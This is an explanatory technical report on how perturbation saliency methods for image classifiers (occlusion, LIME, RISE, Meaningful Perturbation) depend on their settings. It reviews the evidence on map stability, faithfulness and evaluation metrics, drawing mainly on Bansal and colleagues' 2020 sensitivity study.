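# How perturbation saliency maps for image classifiers depend on their settings, and whether settings and masks transfer between models

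## What a perturbation saliency map is and which settings produce it

An image classifier is a program, today nearly always a neural network, that takes an image and returns a score for each class on a fixed list. Most of the work described here uses ImageNet, a photograph collection with 1,000 classes, and classifiers that take images of 224 by 224 pixels. A saliency map is an array the same size as the image that gives each pixel a value for how much it matters to one of those scores. Perturbation methods produce the map by hiding part of the image, running the classifier again and recording how the score changes. For example, if hiding a dog's face lowers the "dog" score from 0.9 to 0.1, the face matters to that score.

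The score comes in two forms. The last layer of the network gives every class a real number, its logit $L_c$, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities that add up to 1:

$$p_c = \frac{e^{L_c}}{\sum_k e^{L_k}}$$

A map can differ depending on whether it explains a class's logit or its softmax probability. Suppose three classes have logits 5, 3 and 1, so the first class has probability 0.87. Hiding a region raises the second logit from 3 to 7 and leaves the first unchanged. The first class's probability falls to 0.12, so a map based on probabilities marks the region as important evidence for that class, while a map based on logits shows nothing there. Fong and Vedaldi (2017) used the softmax probability in *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation*. Most later work builds on their method, Meaningful Perturbation. Fong, Patrick and Vedaldi (2019)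 switched to the logit in *Understanding Deep Networks via Extremal Perturbations and Smooth Masks*.

Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Explaining by Removing*, sorted 26 explanation methods by how each one removes features, which model output it measures, and how it summarizes the results into one value per feature. These choices can be combined in any way, and each brings settings, which are numbers or options the user fixes before running the method. One setting is the fill, the content that replaces removed pixels, which can be a constant colour, noise, a blurred copy of the image or content produced by a generative model. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, conclude from a survey of the field that every method relies on such assumptions, and they ask researchers to report them along with the map.

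### Fixed and random masks

The simplest procedure is occlusion. Zeiler and Fergus, in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013), moved a grey square across the image and monitored the classifier's output. At each position the map records the original score minus the score with the square in place. The user sets the side of the square $p$, the stride $s$ (how far the square moves each time) and the fill. On an image of side $d$ the square takes $\lfloor (d-p)/s + 1 \rfloor$ positions in each direction. On a 224-pixel image, a 29-pixel square with a stride of 3 therefore needs 66 × 66 = 4,356 runs of the classifier. Interpolation then enlarges the 66 by 66 grid to the size of the image. Researchers have not agreed on a size for the square. Selvaraju and colleagues compared six sizes from 10 to 90 pixels in *Grad-CAM* (2016) and chose 35 because the maps looked reasonably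 sharp and smooth.

LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016), hides irregular regions, many at a time. A segmentation algorithm first divides the image into superpixels, which are patches of adjacent, similar pixels. LIME greys out random subsets of these, records the score for each altered image, and fits a linear model that predicts the score from which superpixels are visible. Altered images closer to the original count for more in the fit. Each superpixel's weight in the linear model becomes the saliency value of every pixel inside it, so the map can't show detail finer than a superpixel. The default settings are 50 superpixels and 1,000 altered images, according to *Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models* (2019). Researchers still study how segmentation affects LIME, and *When Superpixels Fail on Documents*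 (2026) compares segmentation strategies on document images.

Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, did away with superpixels. Their method draws a 7 by 7 grid of zeros and ones, each with probability one half, enlarges it smoothly to 256 by 256 pixels, and cuts out a 224 by 224 window at a random offset. It multiplies the image by this mask, which fades the hidden parts to black, and runs the classifier. After $N$ such masks $M_i$, the value of pixel $u$ is

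$$S(u) \approx \frac{1}{N\,\mathbb{E}[M]} \sum_{i=1}^{N} f(x \odot M_i)\, M_i(u)$$

which estimates the average score over the masks that leave $u$ visible. Petsiuk and colleagues used 4,000 masks for VGG16 and 8,000 for ResNet-50, two widely used networks, and chose both numbers by trial. The coarse grid has two purposes. Hiding single pixels independently can swing the score for reasons that have little to do with content, and a mask with 49 free cells needs far fewer samples than one with 50,176.

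### Learning the mask

Occlusion, LIME and RISE need only the classifier's output. Learned-mask methods also need its gradients, and search for one mask instead of averaging over many. They use the gradients to compute how the score would respond to a small change in each value in the mask, and update the mask step by step.

Meaningful Perturbation starts from a perturbation operator $\Phi$, which takes an image $x_0$ and a mask $m$ with a value between 0 and 1 at each pixel. For a constant fill $\mu_0$ it reads

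$$\Phi(x_0; m)(u) = m(u)\,x_0(u) + (1 - m(u))\,\mu_0$$

A noise fill uses a random value in place of $\mu_0$. A blur replaces each pixel with a Gaussian-weighted average of its surroundings, where the Gaussian has width $\sigma_0(1-m(u))$. A pixel with mask value 1 stays unchanged, one with value 0 gets the full blur, and one with value 0.5 gets a blur of half the width.

Throughout this report, a mask value of 1 keeps a pixel and 0 removes it. Papers differ on this convention, and sometimes a single paper is inconsistent. Fong and Vedaldi use 1 for "keep" in their formulas for constant and noise fills, but they print the blur width as $\sigma_0 m(u)$, which blurs exactly the pixels the other two formulas preserve. In the 2019 paper, the blur also preserves pixels where the mask is 1. *SAM* (Bansal, Agarwal and Nguyen, 2020), a study of how sensitive saliency methods are to their settings,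 uses 1 for "remove" when describing Meaningful Perturbation. It also replaces the variable blur with a cross-fade between the image and one fixed blurred copy. The two operators agree at mask values 0 and 1 but differ in between. At 0.5, variable blur smears an edge, while the cross-fade leaves the edge in place at a little over half its contrast. The convention in unfamiliar code can be checked by passing in a mask of all ones. If the image comes back unchanged, 1 means "keep".

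With the operator in hand, Fong and Vedaldi define two games. The deletion game looks for the smallest removal that destroys the score $f_c$ of the target class $c$:

$$\min_m \; \lambda \sum_u (1 - m(u)) + f_c(\Phi(x_0; m))$$

The preservation game looks for the smallest part of the image that maintains it:

$$\min_m \; \lambda \sum_u m(u) - f_c(\Phi(x_0; m))$$

A deletion mask has its low values on the important pixels, so the saliency map is $1-m$. For preservation the map is $m$ itself.

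The deletion and preservation games can give different maps for the same image. If a photograph shows two dogs and either would be enough for the label, deletion has to hide both, but preservation can keep just one. In their *Supplementary Materials for "Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation"*, Fong and Vedaldi judged by eye that deletion gives better maps. They reason that there is always some evidence to delete, while on a hard image that starts with a low score, preservation may have to raise the score, which a mask can hardly do without creating artefacts.

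Artefacts also affect the plain deletion game. Fong and Vedaldi show two examples in which the optimised mask stopped the classifier from recognising the image correctly. In an image of a cup, the mask drew structured swirls along the rim. In a photograph of a pole, it left the pole intact and put sharp marks in the sky. The optimiser had found patterns that disrupt the classifier's output, but these don't show which part of the image the classifier relies on.

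Their remedy is to make such fine patterns hard to form. The optimiser adjusts a small, coarse mask $m$, which the method enlarges and smooths into a full-size mask $M$ before applying it. A total variation penalty makes abrupt differences between neighbouring mask cells expensive. And the image shifts by a few random pixels $\tau$ at every step (jitter), so that a mask which depends on exact alignment stops working. The full loss is

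$$\min_{m} \; \lambda_1 \sum_u (1 - m(u)) + \lambda_2 \sum_u \|\nabla m(u)\|_\beta^\beta + \mathbb{E}_\tau\big[f_c(\Phi(x_0(\cdot - \tau); M))\big]$$

where $\nabla m(u)$ holds the differences between cell $u$ and its neighbours, and $\mathbb{E}_\tau$ is the average over random shifts.

### The published defaults

Fong and Vedaldi give the following values for minimising the softmax probability of GoogLeNet, a 2014 network from Google.

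| Setting | Default | Role |
|---|---|---|
| Optimiser | Adam | Gradient descent that adapts the step size for each mask cell |
| Learning rate | 0.1 | Scale of each update to the mask |
| Iterations | 300 | Number of updates before the method stops |
| Size penalty weight $\lambda_1$ | 0.0001 | Price of removing one mask cell |
| Total variation weight $\lambda_2$ | 0.01 | Price of differences between neighbouring cells |
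| Total variation exponent $\beta$ | 3 | How much more a sharp step costs than a gradual slope |
| Mask resolution | 28 × 28 | Number of values the optimiser can adjust |
| Upsampling factor | 8 | Enlarges the mask to 224 × 224 pixels |
| Mask smoothing $\sigma_m$ | 5 | Gaussian blur on the enlarged mask |
| Jitter | 0 to 3 pixels | Random shift at each update |
| Fill | Gaussian blur, $\sigma_0$ = 10 | What replaces removed pixels |
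| Starting mask | Centred circle | Where the search begins |

In units of probability, removing all 784 cells of a mask adds a size penalty of 784 × 0.0001, or about 0.08. This is mild, since hiding one more cell outweighs its size penalty if it lowers the class probability by more than 0.0001. The smoothness penalty is much stronger. A single jump from 0 to 1 between two neighbouring cells adds 0.01, as much as removing 100 cells. Spreading the same change over five steps of 0.2 adds 0.0004. The exponent of 3 makes this penalty 25 times smaller than that of the single jump; with an exponent of 1, the two would be equal. These figures assume that the code sums over the cells. Code that averages instead needs weights about 784 times larger for the same trade-off.

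To choose the starting mask, the method tries centred circles with radii from 0 to 175 pixels in steps of 5 and takes the smallest one that lowers the score 99% of the way to its value on a fully blurred image. It then softens the circle's edge with a blur of width 10 and shrinks the result to the mask's resolution. If no circle lowers the score enough, the starting mask removes the whole image.

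For their localisation test, Fong and Vedaldi changed these values, raising $\lambda_1$ to 0.001 and lowering $\beta$ to 2. They also minimised the scores of the top five classes together. These changes were meant to cover more of each object with a sharper mask. The jitter also differs between the main paper, where shifts go in one direction from zero, and the supplement, where they go in both. "Meaningful Perturbation with default settings" therefore does not fully specify how a map was produced.

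Later methods change parts of this template. Fong and colleagues fix the mask's area in their extremal perturbations because the three terms of the loss have no common unit. *Model Interpretability and Rationale Extraction by Input Mask Optimization* (2025) proposes a different objective and regularisation to get more detailed masks. In *What Pixels Are Enough?*, Trędowicz, Struski and colleagues (2026) play a preservation game for 2,000 iterations. They penalise a learnable size budget and use a fill that mixes a blurred copy of the image with a heavily distorted one. Their masks end up nearly binary, which makes them easy to read but leaves little information about which of the kept pixels matter most.

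### How researchers measure a map

Two measures compare one map with another. SSIM, the structural similarity index, slides a small window over maps $a$ and $b$, computes

$$\frac{(2\mu_a\mu_b + C_1)(2\sigma_{ab} + C_2)}{(\mu_a^2 + \mu_b^2 + C_1)(\sigma_a^2 + \sigma_b^2 + C_2)}$$

in each position from the local means $\mu$, variances $\sigma^2$ and covariance $\sigma_{ab}$, and averages the results. The constants $C_1$ and $C_2$ only keep the division stable. Identical maps score 1. Spearman's rank correlation ignores the values and compares the order: it ranks the pixels in each map from least to most salient and correlates the ranks, so that 1 means the same order, 0 no relation and −1 the reverse. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison by Krishna and colleagues, over six methods and four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction stayed below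 0.5. Rank correlation is hard to interpret for a nearly binary mask, where most pixels tie or differ by tiny amounts that have little meaning.

Localisation error and the pointing game compare a map with human annotation. For localisation, the evaluator thresholds the map, draws the tightest box around what remains and compares it with a box a person drew around the object. The overlap is the area the boxes share divided by the area they cover together, and anything under 0.5 counts as an error. The threshold is itself a setting, and it can change which method has the lowest error. When Fong and Vedaldi thresholded on the map's values, Meaningful Perturbation had the lowest error of the methods they compared, 44.0%, against 46.1% for excitation backprop, a method that passes a signal backwards through the network. When they thresholded on the share of the map's total energy, excitation backprop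 had the lower error, 38.7% against 43.1%.

The pointing game needs no threshold. It takes the single most salient point and counts a hit if that point lies on the annotated object. The score is hits divided by hits plus misses. The game is poorly suited to learned masks because many of their pixels share the maximum value. Fong and Vedaldi averaged the positions of the tied pixels and scored 37.5% on COCO, a dataset of cluttered everyday scenes. Always pointing at the centre of the image scores 27.9% on the same dataset.

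Petsiuk and colleagues' insertion and deletion scores measure how the classifier's output changes as pixels are added or removed. For the deletion score, the evaluator removes pixels in batches, from most to least salient, and plots the class probability against the fraction removed. The score is the area under the curve, and lower is better. For the insertion score, the evaluator adds pixels in the same order to an empty starting image, and higher is better. The deletion score applies to any map, whether or not the deletion game produced it. On ImageNet with ResNet-50, Petsiuk and colleagues report deletion and insertion scores of 0.108 and 0.727 for RISE, and 0.122 and 0.694 for LIME.

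Insertion and deletion scores hold only for the fill used to compute them. Petsiuk and colleagues replace deleted pixels with a constant, since a classifier easily copes with a small blurred patch. They insert pixels into a blurred image, since a classifier can mistake an oval of pixels on a plain canvas for a balloon. Bansal and colleagues insert into a black image, so their insertion scores are not comparable with those of RISE. According to *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022), sharper maps do better on deletion and more spread-out maps do better on insertion. Both scores are still widely used, and *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (2026) optimises the areas under the two curves directly. A good insertion or deletion score is not independent evidence for a map made that way.

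Filling removed pixels with a constant can leave a visible hole that reveals the class the removal was supposed to erase. Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022) showed this in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* by training a network only on binary masks derived from saliency maps for CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes. The network reached almost 80% accuracy, against 85% for one trained on the full images. Their method, ROAD (Remove and Debias), fills each removed pixel with a weighted mean of its eight neighbours, using weights of 1/6 for each direct neighbour and 1/12 for each diagonal one, and adds a little noise (standard deviation 0.1). Where neighbouring pixels are also missing, it solves for all of them at once as a system of linear equations. The evaluator then tracks accuracy over a whole dataset, removing either the most relevant pixels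 first, where a good map makes accuracy fall fast, or the least relevant first, where accuracy should hold up.

With a constant fill, the rankings of eight saliency methods under the two orders had a correlation of 0.01. With ROAD's fill, the correlation was 0.58, which is much higher but still far from agreement. ROAD also remains sensitive to a map's geometry. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) reports that smoothing a finished map lowered the mean ROAD accuracy in most comparisons, though smoothing adds no information about the classifier.

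### Stable, faithful or convincing

A saliency map can be judged on its stability, its faithfulness to the classifier and its agreement with people, and a good result on one is little evidence of a good result on the others. SSIM and rank correlation help assess stability, which is whether the map would stay similar under different settings. Insertion, deletion and ROAD help assess faithfulness, which is whether the pixels the map ranks highly drive the classifier's score. Localisation error and the pointing game help assess whether the map looks right to a person.

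A saliency method can be stable without being useful, as it would be if it returned the same centred blob for every image. Bansal and colleagues cite a less artificial example from Adebayo and colleagues, who found that some methods behaved like edge detectors and gave similar maps even after random numbers had replaced the network's learned weights. Instability is still a warning sign, and it is common. Bansal and colleagues found that many maps change markedly when a single setting is changed.

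A faithful map can look wrong. For an image that GoogLeNet labelled "chocolate sauce", Meaningful Perturbation highlighted a spoon rather than the jar of sauce. Fong and Vedaldi blurred each by hand and found that hiding the spoon lowered the score more, apparently because the training images for that class contain more spoons than jars. A pointing game with the jar as its target would have counted the map as a miss. Petsiuk and colleagues make the same objection using the example of a car on a road. If the classifier uses the road to recognise the car, a correct map is penalised for highlighting the road.

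A saliency map can also highlight a part of the object that doesn't support the classifier's score, and this error is harder to notice. For a photograph of a truck, a variant of excitation backprop highlighted the back bumper, which most viewers would accept because it is part of the truck. But when Fong and Vedaldi blurred a box around the bumper, the truck score rose from 0.717 to 0.850.

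## Measuring how much a map changes when one setting changes

In 2020, Bansal and colleagues published the main study of how settings affect saliency maps. They ran seven explanation methods at their default settings, changed one setting at a time, and measured how much each new map differed from a reference map. Three of the methods (occlusion, LIME and Meaningful Perturbation) hide parts of the image. The other four use the gradient of the score with respect to each pixel. One of these is SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient over many noisy copies of the image.

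The test images were 1,735 photographs from ImageNet's validation set, randomly sampled from those that all four of the study's classifiers labelled correctly. Two of the classifiers were the ordinary GoogLeNet and ResNet-50. The other two were versions of the same networks trained to be robust to small adversarial pixel changes. During this training, an attack searched for the most damaging change to each image within a distance of 3 (the square root of the summed squared changes), and the classifier was trained on the altered image. Robust training lowered ImageNet accuracy from 68.9% to 50.9% for GoogLeNet and from 75.6% to 56.3% for ResNet-50.

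Bansal and colleagues compared maps using SSIM, Spearman's rank correlation and the correlation between the maps' histograms of oriented gradients (HOG). The HOG measure compares only edges, based on which way they run in each small cell of a map.

| Method | Setting | Reference value | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meaningful Perturbation | Blur radius | 10 | 5, 30 |
| Meaningful Perturbation | Iterations | 300 | 10, 150, 450 |
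| Meaningful Perturbation | Random seed | 0 | 1, 2, 3, 4 |
| Occlusion, wide range | Side of the square | 29 | 5, 17, 41, 53 |
| Occlusion, narrow range | Side of the square | 53 | 52, 54 |
| LIME | Random seed | 0 | 1, 2, 3, 4 |
| LIME | Altered images | 1,000 | 500 |
| SmoothGrad | Noisy copies | 50 | 100, 200, 500, 800 |

The seed is the number that starts a program's random number generator. It carries no information about the image or the classifier, so any change it causes in a map is noise. Meaningful Perturbation's other settings, including learning rate, upsampling and jitter, stayed at their defaults, so the study provides no evidence about their effects.

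The average SSIM between the reference map and the others, from the study's supplement, shows how much the answer depends on both the method and the classifier:

| What changed | GoogLeNet | Robust GoogLeNet | ResNet-50 | Robust ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meaningful Perturbation, seed | 0.74 | 0.96 | 0.72 | 0.95 |
| LIME, seed | 0.59 | 0.71 | 0.56 | 0.67 |
| Occlusion, side 52 to 54 | 0.92 | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.99 |
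| Occlusion, side 5 to 53 | 0.62 | 0.65 | 0.82 | 0.69 |
| SmoothGrad, noisy copies | 0.64 | 0.96 | 0.79 | 0.98 |

SSIM can make a method look more stable than it is. In windows where both maps are flat and close to zero, the two constants in the formula dominate and the score is nearly 1. This may be why occlusion looks more stable on the ordinary ResNet-50 than on the robust one over the wide range of square sizes. Small squares often barely change a confident classifier's score, which leaves the map close to zero, and Bansal and colleagues did not rescale occlusion maps before comparing them.

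### Seed, iterations and blur in Meaningful Perturbation

The average SSIM of 0.72 to 0.74 across seeds was measured on a slightly altered version of Meaningful Perturbation. The published method starts from a centred circle, so the seed doesn't affect the starting mask. Bansal and colleagues started from a random mask instead, arguing that the circle biases the result because most ImageNet photographs have their object in the middle. SSIM also varied widely between images. On the image where the two versions of ResNet-50 differed most, SSIM across seeds was 0.33 for the ordinary network and 0.99 for the robust one.

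Maps for the ordinary classifiers also varied greatly with the number of iterations. Maps for the robust classifiers were 1.4 times as consistent by SSIM. Bansal and colleagues followed the optimization on a photograph of a studio couch. With the robust ResNet-50, the loss settled after about 10 steps and the mask hardly changed afterwards. With the ordinary ResNet-50, the loss kept fluctuating and peaked around step 100. The mask looked clean at step 209, noisy at 289, 309 and 319, clean again at 379 and 409, and noisy at 449. A user who stopped at the default of 300 steps would get a map that depends on where the run was in this cycle. The couch is an extreme case because it was one of two images Bansal and colleagues chose for showing the largest differences between the ordinary and robust networks.

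Bansal and colleagues don't explain why robust classifiers converge so fast, but it may be because their gradients rarely change direction. Adam, the default optimiser, moves each mask value by roughly the learning rate at every step as long as the gradient keeps the same direction. The default learning rate is 0.1 and mask values run from 0 to 1, so a mask value needs about 10 steps to cross the whole range. Convergence in 10 steps is therefore close to the fastest the method allows, and gradients that often changed direction would take longer.

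Adding random noise to an image changes a robust classifier's gradients less than an ordinary classifier's. Bansal and colleagues found that the rank correlation between gradient maps before and after adding noise was about 36 times as high for robust classifiers as for ordinary ones. Meaningful Perturbation also alters the image at every step, through jitter and the changing mask. For an ordinary classifier, each alteration can reverse the gradient at many of the mask's cells, so the mask keeps shifting from step to step.

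Increasing the blur radius from 5 to 30 made maps noisier and more scattered for the ordinary ResNet-50, but smoother and more compact for the robust ResNet-50. The study doesn't explain why. The most likely explanation is that a wider blur changes each pixel more, so each mask cell affects the score more. Small changes to fine texture in scattered places can be enough to change an ordinary classifier's answer. When each cell has a larger effect, the optimiser needs fewer of them, and the size penalty favours masks that use only those few.

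A robust classifier has learned to ignore small changes to an image, in this case those within a distance of 3. One cell of the 28 by 28 mask covers 8 × 8 pixels, or 192 colour values. If the blur shifts each value by 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, the cell adds a distance of $\sqrt{192 \times 0.1^2} \approx 1.4$, and four scattered cells together add about 2.8. This is still within the range covered by training, so the mask has to remove a large part of the object. The mask must spread widely if the blur is narrow, because large shapes stay recognisable. A wide blur erases those shapes, so a compact mask over the object is enough. This explanation fits the maps, but nobody appears to have tested it.

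### What robust classifiers do and do not offer

The accuracy scores of an individual map (localisation error, insertion and deletion) varied 2.4 times less on robust classifiers than on ordinary ones, for changes to seeds, patch sizes and SmoothGrad's noisy copies taken together. The maps were not more accurate, however. With Meaningful Perturbation, the mean localisation error was 29% on both robust networks, against 24% on GoogLeNet and 27% on ResNet-50. Maps of a robust classifier also cannot be used to explain an ordinary one. The robust ResNet-50, for example, classifies many images differently from the ordinary ResNet-50.

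Cleaning up a map can hide this difference. Bansal and colleagues compared SmoothGrad maps for the ordinary ResNet-50 with plain gradient maps for the robust one. As they increased the number of noisy copies, SSIM between the two rose by a factor of up to 1.4. Guided backpropagation, which discards negative signals during the backward pass, raised the similarity from 0.24 to 0.38. The classifiers had not changed, so a user who compared the cleaned maps would conclude that the two networks behave more alike than they do.

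### Patch size in occlusion

The area an occlusion map highlights depends on the size of the occluding square as well as the size of the object. Bansal and colleagues showed this by drawing a tennis ball on a black background of 224 by 224 pixels, once at 19 by 19 pixels and once at 84 by 84. They ran squares with sides of 5, 17, 29, 41 and 53 pixels over both images. On the small ball, the highlighted area grew with the square until it was far larger than the ball. On the large ball, squares of 5, 17 and 29 pixels gave blank maps because the classifier still recognised the ball with a piece missing. Even the 29-pixel square hides at most 12% of the ball's bounding box. Some photographs of very large objects, such as a white fence that filled the frame, gave nearly blank maps even with the 53-pixel square.

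Most of the exaggeration is geometric. A square of side $p$ overlaps an object of side $o$ at $o + p - 1$ positions along each axis. The small ball is 19 pixels wide, so a 53-pixel square overlaps it at 71 positions and can produce a mark 71 pixels wide. The square has only 172 possible positions across a 224-pixel image, so code that stretches the grid of results to the full image widens the mark further, to about 92 pixels. Placing each result at the centre of its square avoids this stretching, but the mark can still be 71 pixels wide.

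Changing the size of the square by one pixel leaves the map looking almost the same but can still change its localisation error. SSIM between maps made with squares of 52, 53 and 54 pixels stayed above 0.92 on all four classifiers. Yet the localisation error of an individual map had an average standard deviation of 0.09 on GoogLeNet and 0.12 on ResNet-50, about a quarter of the mean error in each case. Localisation counts a box as either right or wrong, so a slight shift in the map can move an image across the threshold.

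Robust classifiers brought no consistent gain for large changes in patch size. For LIME, the advantage also failed to appear under all three measures. This may be because, as Bansal and colleagues suggest when discussing LIME, robust training protects against small changes spread over many pixels, which are very different from a grey square or a missing superpixel.

### Seed, samples and superpixels in LIME

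LIME draws its altered images at random, so two runs with different seeds fit the linear model to different data. At the default of 50 superpixels and 1,000 altered images, maps from different seeds had an average SSIM of 0.56 on ResNet-50 and 0.59 on GoogLeNet. The edge-based HOG measure gave much higher scores, but it mostly reflects the superpixel outlines, which stay in place while the weights inside them change. Halving the number of altered images to 500 also changed the maps. On the image where the ordinary and robust ResNet-50 differed most, the ordinary network's maps from 500 and 1,000 altered images had an SSIM of 0.09.

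LIME varied less in a newer test. *Inpainting Insights* (2026) reports 10 LIME runs on each of 100 images, with fixed superpixels and different random samples. Agreement between the runs' rankings of the ten superpixels with the largest average weight was 0.889 by Kendall's W, which runs from 0 to 1. This is equivalent to an average rank correlation of about 0.88 between any two runs. The two results are compatible because noise affects the ten strongest superpixels least, while SSIM also counts the weak ones. LIME's top regions are therefore much more repeatable than the whole map.

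The same test casts some doubt on a proposed remedy, which is to replace the grey fill with content from a generative model. *Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models*, by two of the three people behind the 2020 study, reports that this makes LIME less sensitive to its settings. In *Inpainting Insights*, however, that variant had the lowest agreement between runs, with a W of 0.723. This may be because the model generates different content for each combination of hidden superpixels, which adds variation to the scores LIME fits.

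LIME's average accuracy depends more on the number of superpixels than on the seed because of how LIME samples. If each of 50 superpixels has an even chance of staying visible, an altered image shows 25 of them on average, with a standard deviation of 3.5. The chance that at least 40 stay visible is about 1 in 84,000, so a default run of 1,000 altered images will almost certainly contain none. With 200 superpixels, the visible share clusters even more tightly around one half. Most altered images are then equally damaged, so the classifier's score barely varies among them and the linear model has little to fit. *Using Stratified Sampling to Improve LIME Image Explanations* (2024) describes how the weights shrink as a result, differ less from one another and become progressively less meaningful. Finer superpixels also need more samples because there are more weights to estimate.

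Coarse segments can make a map seem stable only because it has less detail that can change. *Beyond Pixels* (2024) compares segmentation methods over eight LIME runs on a photograph of a gorilla. The watershed algorithm gave more stable weights than most of the other methods, but only because its segments were too broad, with many large ones and a few small ones.

### Grid size and number of masks in RISE

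Bansal and colleagues did not test RISE. RISE users choose the number of masks, the share of cells each mask leaves visible and how fine the grid is, and *Generating detailed saliency maps using model-agnostic methods* (2022) notes that different choices give different maps. Brunke, Agrawal and George tested RISE on ResNet-50 in *Evaluating Input Perturbation Methods for Interpreting CNNs and Saliency Map Comparison* (2021). They ran it three times per image with independent sets of 32,768 masks, about four times the published number, and counted a map as converged if the three results lay within a fixed distance of one another. Maps converged for only 389 of 1,000 ImageNet photographs. That count depends on the distance cut-off, which they set at the peak of the distribution of distances and checked by eye.

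A photograph of several goldfish was among those that failed. Brunke and colleagues suggest that this is because, with half the cells visible, nearly every mask leaves at least one fish in view, so the score stays high. The RISE formula supports this explanation. Suppose the score is 0.9 for every mask. The correct map is then flat, but RISE adds up the scores of the masks that show a pixel and divides by the expected number of such masks, not the actual number. With 8,000 masks, each pixel appears in about 4,000, give or take 45, so the map fluctuates by about 0.01 by chance. Rescaling the map for display turns this noise into apparent hot spots. Using four times as many masks would only halve the noise, while dividing by the actual count for each pixel would remove it.

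When Brunke and colleagues lowered the share of visible cells from 0.5 to 0.1, the three runs on the goldfish image agreed, but only after nearly all 32,768 masks. They report that a smaller share led to convergence when several objects of the same class were visible, but they give no general rule for choosing RISE's settings. Grid size had no consistent effect on whether runs agreed. Finer grids, from 3 by 3 up to 7 by 7, showed individual objects more distinctly, but the distance between runs increased for a photograph of Yorkshire terriers and decreased for one of pugs. Brunke and colleagues found no link between the best grid and the size of the object.

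The number of masks is easier to choose, because sampling noise follows a known law. In *GeoXplain* (2026), which applies RISE to weather models and not to image classifiers, the correlation between maps from independent sets of masks was about 0.06 with 32 masks and 0.68 with 1,024. If two maps correlate at $r$, then maps made with $k$ times as many masks should correlate at

$$r_k = \frac{k\,r}{1 + (k-1)\,r}$$

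This is the Spearman–Brown formula, which psychologists use to predict how much more reliable a longer test would be. For $r = 0.06$ and $k = 32$ it gives 0.67, almost exactly the reported value. A user can run RISE twice with a modest number of masks and calculate how many are necessary. Going from 0.68 to 0.95 takes about nine times as many masks, or roughly 9,200. The formula does not apply to learned masks, because further iterations change the mask instead of averaging out its errors.

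*Segmentation and Smoothing Affect Explanation Quality* (Pihlgren and Främling, 2024) tests which parts of methods like LIME and RISE matter most. It compares more than 300 combinations of segmentation, sampling, smoothing and attribution formula on 1,000 ImageNet images, using AlexNet, VGG-16 and ResNet-50. The score is the area under the class-probability curve when the least important pixels are removed first, minus the area when the most important are removed first. With randomly drawn masks and RISE's formula, the score rose from 16.0% at 50 samples to 22.9% at 400 and 25.6% at both 4,000 and 8,000. LIME's formula scored nearly the same at 8,000 samples, 25.8%.

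The choice of formula mattered a great deal at 50 samples, where LIME's formula scored only 6.8%. The images had up to 49 segments, so the linear model had to find up to 49 weights and a constant. With 50 unknowns and 50 samples, the model can fit the data perfectly, including the noise. Replacing the square grid with superpixels improved the two formulas' scores by 1.0 to 1.4 percentage points when each pixel got its own value, which was less than the gain from extra samples.

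### Why dataset averages hide instability

Papers usually report the average score of a method over a whole dataset, and this average can be steady while individual maps are not. Write the insertion score of image $i$, with a setting at value $v$ and seed $s$, as

$$y_{ivs} = a_i + b_v + c_{iv} + e_{ivs}$$

Here $a_i$ reflects the image, $b_v$ is the shift that the setting causes in every image, $c_{iv}$ is one image's own response to the setting, and $e_{ivs}$ is the random error from the seed. Averaging over $n$ images leaves $b_v$ unchanged. If the errors are independent across images, the standard deviation of their mean shrinks by a factor of $\sqrt{n}$. The responses $c_{iv}$ average out in the same way.

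With Meaningful Perturbation on GoogLeNet, the insertion score of a single image varied across seeds with a standard deviation of 0.040, around a mean of 0.53. Since $\sqrt{1735}$ is about 42, the mean over all the images should vary by only 0.001. Anyone who reran the experiment with a new seed would get the same average to two decimal places and might conclude that the seed is harmless. (If the code resets the seed before each image, every image starts from the same random mask, the errors are no longer fully independent, and the mean will vary somewhat more.)

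The original RISE paper provides a real example. Petsiuk and colleagues ran the method three times on ImageNet with ResNet-50 and reported an insertion score of 0.7267 with a deviation of 0.0006. They took similarly small deviations in the pointing game as evidence that RISE is robust to the randomness of its masks. But averaged over the 50,000 validation images, independent errors with a standard deviation of 0.13 per image would produce the same 0.0006 deviation. The reported deviation is therefore consistent with Brunke and colleagues' finding that most individual maps had not converged even with four times as many masks.

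The averaging argument also applies to the best-known numbers in Bansal and colleagues' study. They calculated the mean score over the dataset for each value of a setting, then took the standard deviation of those means. For insertion scores in Meaningful Perturbation, changing the number of iterations produced a standard deviation 74 times as large as changing the seed did, and changing the blur radius produced one 16.6 times as large. In LIME, changing the number of superpixels produced a standard deviation 130.5 times as large as changing the seed did. These ratios compare dataset means, so they don't measure how much the seed matters, relative to the other settings, for the map a user sees.

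Averaged over the four classifiers, the standard deviation due to the seed is 0.034 for a single image and about 0.0008 for the dataset mean. Changing the number of iterations shifts the dataset mean by 74 times its standard deviation, or about 0.06 for a typical image, which is less than twice the seed's effect on that image. The ratio of 74 depends on the number of images and grows with its square root, so the same effects would give a ratio of about 18 on a sample of 100. For the blur radius, the average shift is only about 0.014, less than half the seed's effect on one image. Blur still matters because it visibly rearranges maps, but it raises the score on some images and lowers it on others, so the changes partly cancel in the average.

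The ratios also depend on the range of the sweep. Iterations ran from 10 to 450, a factor of 45, and the blur radius ran from 5 to 30, a factor of 6, while seeds have no range to widen. After 10 iterations, a mask cell has barely had time to cross its full range, so the sweep compares unfinished masks with finished ones. A sweep from 250 to 350 iterations would probably give a far smaller ratio. The figure of 74 shows that very short runs give systematically different scores, but it is little evidence of how much scores differ between 300 and 400 iterations.

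### Which classifiers the evidence covers

Nearly all of these measurements come from convolutional networks, which combine information from small neighbourhoods of pixels. The Meaningful Perturbation sweeps cover GoogLeNet, ResNet-50 and their robust versions. The evidence for RISE and LIME also includes AlexNet and VGG-16, and *Beyond Pixels* used EfficientNetB4. Many current classifiers are vision transformers, which split the image into patches and exchange information between them. As of December 2026, no one appears to have published a repeat of the Meaningful Perturbation sweeps on a vision transformer.

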